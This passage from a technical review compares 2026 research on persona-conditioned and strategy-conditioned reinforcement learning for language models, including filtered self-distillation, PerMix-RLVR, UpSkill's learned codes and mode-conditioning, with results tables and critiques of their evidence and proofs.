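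Because the filter keeps only correct responses, an instruction does not have to suit every problem. If it misleads the model, most of the resulting rollouts are wrong and the distillation term excludes them. Without the filter, the plain policy would also imitate the failures, which are common. In one ordinary training run, the model still solved only about 40% of a sample of its training problems after 400 steps. The filter does not remove irrelevant habits that the correct responses share, though. The plain policy learns these too, because the distillation term includes no wrong responses to counteract them.

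### Results for single attempts

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off on about 14,100 problems, limiting each response to 4,096 tokens. They tested it only without personas, on MATH-500 and four 30-question competition exams, two from the AIME and two from the HMMT, a student tournament. They chose each run's checkpoint by its score on 200 training problems rather than on test questions. The table compares each variant with ordinary DAPO training over the same number of runs.

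| Variant | Runs | Accuracy | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward term and filtered distillation | 5 | 0.256 | 0.244 |
| Reward term alone, instructions kept in the prompt | 5 | 0.248 | 0.244 |
| Instructions removed, rewards applied to the plain policy | 3 | 0.247 | 0.245 |
| Reward term and unfiltered distillation | 1 | 0.210 | 0.241 |
| Reward term and filtered distillation, β = 0.5 | 1 | 0.208 | 0.241 |

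The full method scored 0.012 higher than ordinary training (95% interval from +0.006 to +0.016), with a higher average on all five benchmarks. The gain is small, about a third of a question on a 30-question exam, but ordinary training itself added only 0.043 to the untrained model's 0.201. The method needs no extra rollouts, although each training step takes about 1.35 times as much GPU time.

With the reward term alone, which leaves the transfer to shared parameters, the gain was 0.005 (interval −0.006 to +0.018). Distillation added another 0.008 (−0.003 to +0.016). Both intervals include zero, so the evidence that the full method beats ordinary training is stronger than the evidence that distillation is the reason.

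Removing the instructions and retraining on the same text brought no clear gain and produced the very long responses described in the previous section. Unfiltered distillation scored 12.9% lower than ordinary training in relative terms. That result comes from only one run, and single runs were unreliable in this study. For example, the gain from the reward term alone shrank from 0.029 in one run to 0.013 over three runs and 0.005 over five. Still, unfiltered distillation did worse on every benchmark.

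With a limit of 8,192 tokens, average accuracy over three runs rose from 0.287 to 0.297. The whole gain came from one run, in which the method led by 0.036, and it trailed by 0.004 in each of the other two.

The method did not help Qwen3-4B at the shorter limit. Accuracy fell from 0.361 to 0.345 (interval for the change: −0.036 to +0.008), and the reward term alone scored 0.358. Dilkes and colleagues connect this to the coverage test on the untrained model, where the instructions lowered coverage at this size. Response length may also have contributed. In the later tests with 256 attempts per problem, 9.7% of the distilled model's responses hit the limit, against 1.2% after ordinary training. Its single-attempt accuracy was 0.215, against 0.229. If one in six of the extra cut-off responses would otherwise have been correct, that would account for the difference in accuracy.

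### Coverage after training

For the coverage tests, Dilkes and colleagues took one checkpoint per method and made 256 attempts at each of the 120 competition problems. These are the results at 1.7 billion parameters:

| Training and test prompt | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, plain prompt | 0.104 | 0.271 | 0.483 |
| Instruction-conditioned exploration, plain prompt | 0.118 | 0.286 | 0.475 |
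| Instruction-conditioned exploration, instructions restored | 0.118 | 0.293 | 0.508 |

Under the plain prompt, the model trained with instructions was more accurate on a single attempt than the model trained without them, but it solved 57 problems at least once, compared with 58. With the instructions restored, it solved 61. Training with instructions therefore made the model more reliable under the plain prompt without giving it the wider coverage that the instructions provide. The model apparently retained some approaches but still needed the instructions to use them. The difference of four problems, measured on one checkpoint, could also be luck.

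This result is to be expected because distillation can transfer only the solutions that turn up in training. If the model solves a problem at a constant rate of once in 256 attempts, seven passes through the training set with eight rollouts each have only about a 20% chance of producing at least one correct solution. Such problems add to pass@256 but rarely give the plain policy anything to imitate. In Song and colleagues' terms, the instructions helped the search during training but did not make the final model's outputs more varied. Users who plan to make many attempts would do better to keep the instructions in the prompt, at least with the smaller model. With the larger one, restoring them lowered pass@256 from 0.642 to 0.617.

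### How strong is the evidence?

Dilkes and colleagues list several limitations. The most serious is probably that they chose the winning variant partly on its results in the first runs, then included those runs in the final average. Judging from the published averages, the last two runs added gained only about 0.006, half the headline figure, though rounding makes this estimate rough. The benchmarks are also small and test overlapping skills, so winning on all five is less impressive than it sounds. MATH-500 was probably in Qwen3's training data, but this matters less because both training methods started from the same model.

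None of the variants adds filtered distillation to ordinary training without instructions, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the instructions. Extra imitation of correct rollouts might improve the plain policy even if the model had written all of them under the plain prompt.

### Hints written for each problem

*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* uses mathematical ideas as hints, each written for a single problem, whereas instruction-conditioned exploration uses the same five instructions for every problem. GPT-4o mini, which wrote the hints, failed all 16 attempts on about a third of a sample of the training problems, so it was not simply passing on solutions. The transfer term that Lee and colleagues add moves the plain policy towards better rollouts and away from worse ones, whereas Dilkes and colleagues use only correct rollouts.

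Both studies suggest that shared parameters alone produce little transfer when a group mixes several conditions. Without its transfer term, the hint method barely outperformed ordinary GRPO.

The main results, in percent, are below. The mathematics figures are averages over five benchmarks.

| Model and task | GRPO, 8 rollouts | GRPO, 32 rollouts | Hints, 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, mathematics | 45.4 | 48.7 | 48.9 |
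| Olmo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, mathematics | 26.8 | 28.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, coding | 30.8 | 31.4 | 33.5 |

In mathematics, the hints helped about as much as quadrupling the number of rollouts. For the Qwen model, using them took about a third as much computation as GRPO with 32 rollouts, but 44% more than GRPO with eight. These results come from one random seed, and the baseline was unstable. With 64 rollouts, GRPO lowered the Olmo model's score from 22.5% before training to 16.0%.

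Selecting the most helpful hints did not improve training. Lee and colleagues had five hints written for each problem and kept the two that most improved pass@16. The trained model scored 55.2% on four of the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% when the model wrote its own hints and 59.8% when the hints were not selected. They conclude that hints help by adding variety rather than by being the best advice. A very helpful hint may also lead to solutions that are hard to reproduce without it.

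The plain policy in this study seemed to gain coverage relative to ordinary training, beating the eight-rollout GRPO model on the AIME at every number of attempts tested. Lee and colleagues also describe a geometry problem that their model solved in 6 of 32 attempts with the shoelace formula, which gives a polygon's area from the coordinates of its corners. The GRPO model tried the formula once and never got the answer. They chose this problem because the two models differed on it, so it illustrates what transfer could look like but can't show how much occurred overall.

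### Letting the model write its own strategy

Another solution is to keep the strategy after training. In strategy-guided exploration, a method for agents that act over many steps, the model writes a short strategy before each action, both in training and in use. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, vary these strategies in two ways:

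- The model samples the strategy at a higher temperature than the rest of its output. In one phone-control task, ordinary sampling produced taps at slightly different points on the file name. Varied strategies produced taps on different controls, including the menu that the task required.
- Some training prompts include a strategy from an earlier attempt. If it failed, the prompt tells the model to criticize it and propose another. If it succeeded, the prompt presents it as inspiration.

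Only the text about earlier attempts is removed after training, so little has to be transferred. The baselines also wrote a strategy before acting, so the comparison isolates the effect of the two techniques. Over three runs, accuracy was 29.2% on unseen coding problems, compared with 22.0% for GRPO, and 36.7% on unseen phone-control tasks, compared with 21.9%.

On the coding problems used for training, the model solved 73% on a single attempt. Its untrained version had solved only 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts, so the trained model solved some problems that the untrained one never did. Coding is a more favorable setting than competition mathematics because the agent gets feedback from running its programs. The method barely helped a 600-million-parameter model, which Szot and colleagues attribute to weak planning. It also slows every action, since the model has to write a strategy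 first.

The next table compares the four methods. Their models, benchmarks and baselines differ, so the methods can't be ranked by the size of their gains.

| Study | Text added in training | How the finished model benefits | Accuracy, baseline → method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 13 format templates | Shared parameters | 53.9 → 56.2 (Qwen3-1.7B) |
| Dilkes and colleagues | Five fixed strategy instructions | Imitation of correct rollouts | 24.4 → 25.6 (Qwen3-1.7B) |
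| Lee and colleagues | Two hints per problem | Imitation weighted by advantage | 45.4 → 48.9 (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) |
| Szot and colleagues | The model's own strategies and earlier attempts | It still writes strategies | 22.0 → 29.2 (Qwen3-4B-Instruct, coding) |

### Limits of self-distillation

Much of the 2026 research on self-distillation reverses the roles in Dilkes and colleagues' method. In this approach, called on-policy self-distillation, the student writes each rollout from the plain prompt, and a copy of the model with extra information in its prompt, often a full solution, supplies a target for every token. Its problems apply to personas only by analogy, because a persona does not contain the answer.

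Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, come closest to testing strategy instructions. They gave the teacher either a full solution or less information, such as the name of a suitable method. Compared with the full solution, the named method lowered the trained student's score by 3.1 points at 1.7 billion parameters, but raised it by 0.7 at 4 billion and 1.6 at 8 billion. Even the smallest student improved on its untrained score with the named method, from 35.9% to 40.8%. These are single runs, scored at the best checkpoint for each benchmark. Dilkes and colleagues saw gains only in their smaller model, but they compared instructions with ordinary training, not with full solutions, so the two results don't contradict each other.

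Part of the benefit may not depend on the added text having information about the problem. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) reports that self-distillation still works when the teacher's prompt contains a worked solution to a different problem. A study of personas that uses self-distillation therefore needs a control in which the teacher's prompt contains an irrelevant persona or unrelated text.

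A more direct concern is the loss of variety. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026), the teacher's prompt includes one of the student's own correct rollouts as a demonstration. The table gives percentages averaged over four sets of science questions and three runs.

| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
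| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Their explanation starts from the policy that self-distillation would reach if it could optimize perfectly. In the simplest case, with no extra penalty for leaving the original policy π₀, it is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(E[log (π₀(y | x, d) / π₀(y | x))])

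where d is a demonstration and the average is over demonstrations. A response gains probability if demonstrations tend to make it more likely. Suppose a model solves a problem with approach A in 32% of attempts and with approach B in 8%, and that a demonstration doubles the probability of its own approach and halves that of the other. Four-fifths of the demonstrations use A, so the ratio of A to B rises from 4 to about 9. A reward that treats both approaches equally would leave the ratio at 4 under the same idealization, although real GRPO training also narrows.

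By this formula, equal numbers of A and B demonstrations would also leave the ratio at 4. On a path-finding task, Nicolicioiu and colleagues used demonstrations from other models at several levels of variety, and the students' solutions stayed uniform at every level. Training minimizes the divergence in the reverse direction, which penalizes the loss of a rare approach only slightly.

Instruction-conditioned exploration should be less prone to this. Its distillation term alone favors a plain policy that reproduces the correct rollouts in the proportions they occur in. Its pass@256 was almost the same as after ordinary training, so distillation did not visibly add to the loss of coverage.

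Self-distillation can also damage how a model reasons. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found performance drops of up to 40% in mathematics. A teacher with rich information in its prompt expresses little doubt, and the student learns to sound equally certain, even on problems where doubt would have led it to change its approach. The effect should be weaker when the teacher's prompt contains a strategy instruction, which reveals much less than a solution, but a persona written to sound confident might cause something similar.

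Self-distillation can also lower a model's scores when it trains on several subjects in turn. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. After the first stage, self-distillation with a frozen teacher scored 56.4% on mathematics, against 44.7% for GRPO. By the end, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. GRPO finished above the untrained model in every category. Self-distillation with a teacher that followed the student quickly did even worse and collapsed after the third stage. In Dilkes and colleagues' method, the teacher and student are the same model, so the teacher changes with every update, but their experiments cover only mathematics.

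*Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits the teacher's influence. A program that checks the answer determines whether an update encourages or discourages a response. The teacher, whose prompt contains another model's reasoning, changes only how strongly the update penalizes each token in a failed response. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 4.7 points over the untrained model in all 12 combinations of models tested. A persona-conditioned copy could serve as the teacher in this design, and the plain policy would then not have to imitate the persona's style. But a persona provides no solution to check a failed response against, so the teacher's token probabilities may do little to locate the mistake.

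## Training a model that keeps its personas or modes

Developers can keep a persona available after training, so that users or software choose it for each request, instead of transferring everything the model finds with it into the plain policy. The condition can be a written persona, a set of roles that the model adopts within one response, or a number or label whose meaning the model learns in training. Keeping these conditions available is useful only if the model still behaves differently under each one and none of them reduces accuracy much.

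### Written personas that stay usable

A persona can change a model's accuracy a good deal, and users can't easily predict which one will help. Oh and colleagues therefore want a model that stays accurate under any persona and still plays it convincingly. They measure steadiness with the persona stability score:

PSS = accuracy under the worst persona / accuracy under the best persona

A model that scores 40% as a kindergartener and 50% as a mathematician has a PSS of 0.8. A PSS of 1 means the persona does not affect accuracy.

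The researchers first compared publicly available models under 16 personas, including a lawyer, a carpenter and someone "dumb and lazy". On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B had a PSS of 0.96 and Llama-3.1-8B had 0.71. Qwen3-8B learned from the outputs of larger models trained with RLVR, while Llama's training did not include RLVR, so the researchers suspect that RLVR makes models more consistent across personas. But Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.93 without it. Accuracy probably explains part of the difference, because a model that solves most problems under every persona is unlikely to have a low ratio.

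RLVR may also weaken role-play. A language model judged which of two solutions sounded more like a kindergartener's, and it chose Llama-3.1-8B's in 50% of comparisons and the RLVR-trained Qwen3-32B's in 33%. These two models differ in many other ways, so Oh and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, with and without personas. Their method, PerMix-RLVR, uses 25 personas in training, including a chef, a Zen master and Harry Potter, and bases the reward only on the answer. They tested the model with 16 personas that were not used in training.

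### Training as a filter on styles

Oh and colleagues explain the method with an idealized version of RLVR, which maximizes the success rate minus β times the divergence from the original model. The best possible policy then multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(1/β) and rescales the total to 1. If the original model solves a problem with probability μ under some persona, the trained model solves it with probability

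α(μ, β) = e^(1/β)μ / (e^(1/β)μ + 1 − μ)

If β ≈ 0.46, e^(1/β) is about 9. A mathematician persona that solved the problem half the time now solves it 4.5 / (4.5 + 0.5) = 90% of the time. A kindergartener persona that solved it 10% of the time now solves it 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9) = 50% of the time. The PSS for this problem rises from 0.20 to 0.56. As β approaches zero, both success rates approach 100%.

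The researchers describe this as a filter on styles. Suppose the kindergartener persona refuses 80% of the time because the numbers are too big, and otherwise does the calculation in simple words and gets it right half the time. Training multiplies the weight of each style by 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × its success rate, so the weight of refusing is multiplied by 1 and that of the simple explanation by 5. After rescaling, the simple explanation accounts for 56% of responses instead of 20%. Its success rate rises to 90%, so the persona succeeds 50% of the time overall, which matches the formula for α. Training makes refusals rarer but can leave the childish vocabulary in place.

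On this account, ordinary RLVR filters only the styles that occur under the plain prompt, so a kindergartener persona's refusals may remain after training. This fits one of the paper's examples, in which the model is asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3). Before RLVR, the model declines, saying its teacher has only taught it the numbers up to 10. After ordinary RLVR, it starts with the same excuse, then does the calculation but leaves the answer unsimplified as √117. After PerMix-RLVR, it gets help from an imaginary friend and reaches the simplified answer, 3√13.

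The filter account assumes that style and reasoning are separate, so a persona may change how often each style occurs but has no further effect on the reasoning once the style is fixed. This is hard to believe for some of the training personas. The anxious persona must double-check every step, and the minimalist must use as few characters as possible, so both prompts directly change how much reasoning the model does. Counting these differences as style would make style include much of the reasoning.

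Oh and colleagues concede that the two are entangled in practice. The formula for α doesn't depend on their being separate, since it follows from the idealized optimum and a reward of 0 or 1. But the assumption that they are separate matters for new personas, because if a style works equally well whichever persona uses it, what the model learns as a chef or a pilot should also help it as a carpenter.

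Another gap between the theory and the experiments is that the paper proves the PSS can't fall on any single problem, but the experiments measure it over a whole benchmark, where it can fall. Suppose persona A solves each of two problems half the time, while persona B nearly always solves one and almost never solves the other. Both average 50%, so the PSS is 1. With the multiplier of 9, A rises to 90% on both problems and B stays near 50% on average, so the PSS falls to about 0.56.

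### What PerMix-RLVR improved

The table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500 across the 16 test personas. The last column gives a score from 1 to 5 on PersonaGym, a role-playing benchmark, for how consistently the model keeps its assigned identity. In the last two rows, the model was trained to imitate written solutions instead of learning from rewards.

| Training | Worst persona | Mean | Best persona | PSS | Persona consistency |
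|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 42.5 | 46.0 | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 34.0 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 41.0 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 0.818 | 3.41 |
| Personas in the prompt, plain solutions | 33.0 | 34.2 | 35.3 | 0.880 | 2.88 |
| Personas in the prompt, solutions in the persona's style | 24.8 | 37.4 | 41.2 | 0.591 | 3.31 |

(The PSS is slightly lower than the ratio of the accuracies shown, perhaps because the researchers calculated it for each test run and then averaged.)

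PerMix-RLVR mainly makes the model's performance vary less across personas. Compared with ordinary RLVR, the worst persona gained 7.0 points, the mean gained 0.3 and the best persona lost 1.0. A 7-point rise for one of 16 personas would by itself add 0.44 to the mean, so the other 15 may have gained nothing on average. The method still helps someone who wants a particular persona for reasons other than accuracy, such as a children's tutor, but not someone who can use the best persona.

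The test personas are new, but the kindergartener in the test set closely resembles the elementary school student in the training set. If the model did worst on the kindergartener, which seems likely given the refusals, much of the improvement may come from practice with a similar role.

The PSS can also be misleading on its own. The model that learned to give plain solutions regardless of persona has the highest PSS in the table, but its mean accuracy is 8 points below the untrained model's. The PSS drops to zero if a single persona fails every problem, so it is not very informative on very hard benchmarks. It also depends on the setup, since the same untrained Llama model scored 0.71 in the comparison of public models and 0.62 in this experiment.

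The role-playing result is encouraging because the reward did not depend on the persona. But identity is only one of PersonaGym's five measures. The average of all five rose from 2.79 with ordinary RLVR to 2.87, while the scores for avoiding toxic replies and for justifying actions in character fell.

PerMix-RLVR did worse than ordinary RLVR on harder mathematics, with a mean accuracy of 3.8% on AIME 2024 compared with 5.8%. The untrained model scored 2.7%. On the easy coding problems in LiveCodeBench, both methods averaged 26.4%. The paper doesn't report the trained models' accuracy without a persona, so it is unclear whether training made them better or worse in that setting.

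### Several roles in one chain of thought

MultiRole-R1, the model that Wang and colleagues trained mainly for subjective questions, considers several roles within a single response. Its training has four steps:

1. The model proposes roles for each question and writes several chains of reasoning for each role. For every role, the researchers keep the answer that it gives most often.
2. They join the chains of three roles in random order, with a phrase between them in which the model turns to the next perspective. If the right answer depends on the role, each role keeps its own. Otherwise, the majority answer becomes the final one.
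3. They discard the longest and shortest tenth of the examples, along with badly formatted ones, and fine-tune the model on the remaining 2,700.
4. They train it further with GRPO, using a reward for accuracy and a smaller one for diversity.

The personas therefore enter when the researchers build the fine-tuning data. The reinforcement learning step doesn't give each rollout its own persona, so the results are only indirect evidence about persona-conditioned rollouts. The test prompts also supply the roles. For example, for a question about where a dentist's patients with mouth injuries came from, the response begins with a sentence naming an emergency room doctor, a police officer and an accident analyst. These tests don't show what the model does when it isn't given roles.

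The next table averages the published accuracies over four models and six benchmarks.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary step-by-step prompt | 67.0 |
| Untrained, made to keep thinking from further roles | 72.1 |
| Fine-tuned on multi-role reasoning | 74.8 |
| Fine-tuned, then GRPO with the accuracy reward | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned, then GRPO with both rewards | 77.8 |

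Almost half of the total gain appears before any training, when the researchers stop the model from finishing and make it continue from another role's perspective. Fine-tuning then adds 2.7 points, GRPO adds 2.1 and the diversity reward adds 1.0. For the smallest model, the diversity reward slightly lowered average accuracy.

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to diversity of perspective, but their breakdown of it is inconsistent. In the introduction, they credit fine-tuning with 8.3 points and reinforcement learning with 6.6, which add up to more than the 10.6-point total. In a later section, they give 7.5 and 3.1. More importantly, they test no variant fine-tuned on equally long reasoning without roles, so longer reasoning could account for part of the gain they attribute to perspectives.

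The training questions cover social bias, opinions in different countries, and ethics, but accuracy also rose on mathematics. On AIME 2024, a 30-question exam, the four models scored an average of 5.8 percentage points higher than with the step-by-step prompt. The diversity reward contributed 0.7 of those points, or about a fifth of a question.

### What the diversity reward measures

The diversity reward combines eight measures of the text, such as the share of distinct words, the variation in sentence length and the overlap between neighboring sentences. Each measure describes wording or sentence structure and is calculated from a single response, so eight identical rollouts would each earn the full reward as long as their shared text was internally varied.

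The measures may also give short responses higher scores, because they tend to repeat fewer words. Average response length dropped from 850 words to 658 when Wang and colleagues added the diversity reward to GRPO. They take this as evidence that diversity makes reasoning more efficient, but the scoring could have caused some of the drop.

The best evidence for the diversity reward comes from one model on the country-opinion questions, where pass@5 rose during training with the reward and fell without it. However, these questions are multiple-choice, some with only two options, so more varied guesses would also raise pass@5.

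According to the paper, the diversity reward guides learning without changing the optimal policy. The proof relies on a known result about potential-based rewards. Such a reward gives every unfinished text s a value Φ(s), and each step from s to the next text s′ earns

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ discounts later steps. Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel. If the finished text has a value of zero, the discounted total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt. Every response to a prompt then gets the same total, so the extra reward can't change which response is best.

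The actual diversity reward scores the finished text and gives different responses different totals, so it isn't of this form. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.9 and diversity a weight of 0.1. Losing one percentage point of accuracy lowers the reward by 0.009, and raising the diversity score by 0.1 increases it by 0.010. The best policy under this reward would give up that much accuracy for that much diversity, so the optimum has changed.

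A second argument in the paper contradicts the proof. Wang and colleagues note that the diversity reward gives GRPO something to learn from when all rollouts in a group are correct or all are wrong, but this works only if the reward differs between rollouts. A potential-based reward would add the same amount to each rollout, and GRPO would remove it by subtracting the group mean. Because the diversity reward does differ, the update in an all-wrong group reinforces whichever wrong answers have the most varied wording. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges even tiny differences to the size of an ordinary advantage.

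### Learned codes: UpSkill

In UpSkill, Shah and colleagues train a model to respond differently to numbered codes whose meanings aren't set in advance. Each problem is preceded by a prefix such as "Strategy 3", which contains one of five numbers. After training, the model makes five attempts at a problem, one with each number. Training aims to maximize the mutual information between the code z and the response to a task x. With five equally common codes, the maximum is log 5 ≈ 1.61, reached when the code can always be identified from the response.

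During training, the model earns a bonus for each token t of a response:

log [p(token t | x, z, earlier tokens) / average of the same probability over all five codes]

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 under code 3 and 0.1 under each of the other four codes. The average is 0.18, so with code 3 in the prompt the token's reward is log(0.5 / 0.18) ≈ 1.02. The reward would reach its maximum of 1.61 if the model wrote the token only under code 3, and it would be zero if the token were equally likely under every code.

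The average gives all five codes equal weight at every token, even when earlier tokens have already made the code obvious. A feature that runs through the whole response therefore keeps earning the bonus. Language is one such feature, and in one Qwen model some codes came to mean answering in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax. In a Llama model, one code produced chaotic, self-referential text with an accuracy of 54.6%. Two others gave clean step-by-step solutions, and the remaining two were more narrative or more verbose. The bonus does not require the codes to stand for different mathematical methods.

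Shah and colleagues first tried the method on a toy task in which a very small model is given three digits and has to combine two of them with an arithmetic operation to make the third. With ordinary training, pass@1 and pass@5 both ended at 79.3%, so extra attempts did not help. With the bonus, different codes specialized in different operations, and pass@5 reached 89.7%, but pass@1 was only 39.0%.

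A small penalty for moving away from the starting model was simpler than the bonus and worked better. The comparison had used no such penalty. With the penalty and no bonus, the same starting model reached a pass@5 between 92.7% and 94.4%, with a pass@1 above 90%. Adding the bonus to the penalty usually lowered pass@5.

They then trained three larger models on 2,000 GSM8K problems and tested them on another 500. The table shows percent accuracy for the run with the highest pass@5 under each method.

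| Model | Measure | Untrained | Correctness reward | Correctness reward and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 | 53.4 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@5 | 86.0 | 89.8 | 93.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | pass@1 | 77.0 | 84.2 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | pass@5 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | pass@1 | 31.2 | 36.2 | 20.4 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | pass@5 | 70.4 | 75.6 | 60.6 |

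The Qwen result is the strongest because both measures improved. But the untrained model's pass@1 seems low for such easy problems, so part of the gain may come from the model writing answers that the checker can parse more easily. Training on the bonus alone, with no reward for correctness, still raised pass@1 to 61.6%, which would fit this explanation.

For Llama, the bonus raised pass@5 by 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500, and lowered the single-attempt score by 6.2 points. The paper reports a mean gain of about 3 points in pass@5 for both Qwen and Llama. For Llama, that figure comes from comparing one run that used the bonus with the average of two ordinary runs, one of which finished below the untrained model. The Llama run with the bonus also had a slightly negative average bonus at the end of training, according to the appendix, so it's doubtful that the codes explain its gain.

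The smallest model got worse on both measures. It often got stuck repeating the same word or phrase, and Shah and colleagues suspect that its small size or its earlier distillation was the cause. Training in general collapsed easily, because a model can make its codes distinguishable simply by producing a different kind of gibberish for each one. The paper evaluates only runs in which both the correctness reward and the bonus rose, which happened in just five of the 12 runs with the bonus.

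The learned codes didn't generalize well either. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, models trained with the bonus generally did no better than those trained without it. Training with 10 or 20 codes instead of five didn't improve pass@k, possibly because most GSM8K problems have only one or two broad solutions.

### What the mutual information guarantees

Shah and colleagues also prove that mutual information limits how much the codes can improve pass@k. The bounds apply to the share of the possible improvement that the codes achieve:

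G = (pass@k with codes − pass@k without) / (1 − pass@k without)

Writing I for the mutual information, they show that

1 − exp(−kη²I² / 2φ²) ≤ G ≤ 1 − exp(−kI / 4(1 − u)²)

Here u is the accuracy of the best code, φ = k log k / (k − 1), and η measures how strongly accuracy has to change when a code changes the model's responses.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that choosing a code at random gives the same distribution of responses as the original model. Training changes the model, so this holds only roughly, and the main GSM8K experiments had no penalty to enforce it. The second is that whenever a code changes the responses, its accuracy differs from the original model's by at least η times the size of the change. A code that only translates the solution into Spanish could leave accuracy unchanged, in which case η is zero and the lower bound guarantees no improvement.

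Even with both assumptions, the bounds are wide. For five perfectly distinguishable codes (I = 1.61), with η = 0.1 and a best accuracy of 50%, the codes achieve between 1.6% and 99.97% of the possible improvement. The result does show that codes can't help unless they change the responses, but high mutual information doesn't guarantee a useful gain.

### Labels for modes that the data already contain

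In mode-conditioning, Wu and colleagues label each training solution by kind, and the model learns what the labels mean by imitating the labeled solutions. They also test a version with a separate model for each kind. After training, both versions split attempts evenly among the modes. By the earlier inequality, an even split is better when a model has no reliable way to pick the better mode for each task.

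Their main test is Countdown, a game where the player combines four numbers to reach a target. A program can search for the answer depth-first, following one line of calculation as far as it goes, or breadth-first, comparing many short lines before extending any of them. Both searches skip some possibilities to save time, so each solves some problems that the other misses. The training data had about 97,000 depth-first solutions and 65,000 breadth-first ones.

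An ordinary model trained on this mixture tended to use the same search on almost every attempt at a given problem. Balancing the data helped only somewhat. Using labels or separate models made the split between searches on each problem close to even. Separate models raised pass@1024 by up to 8 points on ordinary problems and up to 20 points on problems that only one search could usually solve. Their pass@1 was the same or slightly lower.

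Training a single model with mode labels also beat ordinary training at most model sizes. As a control, Wu and colleagues divided the training data at random instead of by search method. The random division sometimes helped too, but less than dividing by search method, so the content of the modes mattered.

The modes in the mathematics experiments are closer to personas. They were the reasoning styles of two teacher models, and the label indicated which style the student should use. The teachers were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 for long solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B for short ones. Mixing the teachers' solutions without labels worked no better than using the best teacher alone. With mode-conditioning on the long solutions, a 7-billion-parameter model needed 256 attempts per problem on AIME 2025 to match what ordinary training reached with 1,024. This fourfold reduction applies to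 users who can run hundreds of attempts and check them, and it doesn't measure accuracy on a single attempt.

On the short solutions, one model trained with labels generally did better than a separate model for each style, probably because the two styles share most of the mathematics. The method can also identify modes by grouping training examples that would change the model's parameters in similar ways. This grouping separated the short solutions by teacher almost perfectly, and it improved pass@k by up to 10 points on a dataset without known modes.

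Wu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the separate models. The pair matched the pass@1 of a model with ordinary fine-tuning and had a higher pass@k for two or more attempts. The result was similar with a reward designed for pass@k.

However, they did not try reinforcement learning on a single model with labels. They expect this would need an extra reward for following the label, since training could otherwise erase the difference between modes. Separate models can't merge in this way, so their success doesn't show that labels or personas in one model would survive. Two models can also make different mistakes just because they trained separately, and the reinforcement learning comparison doesn't include a pair trained on randomly divided data to test for this.

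### Mixing roles inside the model

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Minds*, turn written roles into vectors that they add to a language model's internal activations, without changing the model itself. They start with seven roles, such as mathematician, skeptic and doctor, and measure how each one shifts the activations. They use the resulting vectors as the starting point for a larger set, which they then adjust through training. For each question, a small network called a router picks a few vectors and blends them into one.

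After supervised training, GRPO trains only the router. Each rollout in a group uses a different random choice of vectors, and GRPO makes the choices that earn higher rewards more likely. In effect, the router learns which mixture of roles suits each question.

Across five benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 65.9% without a role, 66.6% with written roles and 69.3% with the router. Qwen3-8B averaged 69.7%, 69.8% and 71.5%, respectively. The router was roughly as accurate as the better systems in which several agents discuss a question, and it used about a twentieth of the tokens. The figures for written roles are averages over all seven roles, including the doctor on mathematics problems, so a program that picked a suitable written role for each question might close some of the gap with the router.

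After training, the router always makes the same choice for a given question, so it can improve a single answer but doesn't give repeated attempts different roles. Users who want several different attempts would have to sample the router's choices at random, as is done during training.

### Choosing between written personas and learned codes

Written personas are preferable when people need to know what they are choosing. A user can roughly predict what a "skeptical auditor" will do, whereas "Strategy 3" may refer to a method, a language or nothing useful. Shah and colleagues themselves note that asking for specific strategies in words produces interpretable ones more efficiently.

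Written personas are also easier to change. A developer can add a new one after training, and the PerMix-RLVR results suggest that the model will handle it. Adding a sixth code to UpSkill would require more training. A code chosen for being distinguishable also can't replace a persona that is part of the product, such as a tutor or a game character.

Learned codes make more sense when a program checks the answers, there is enough compute for many attempts, and nobody knows which approaches will work. In that case the wording hardly matters, as long as the codes solve different problems. If the training data already contain distinct kinds of solution, labels are the safer choice, because imitation ties each label to a real approach from the start.

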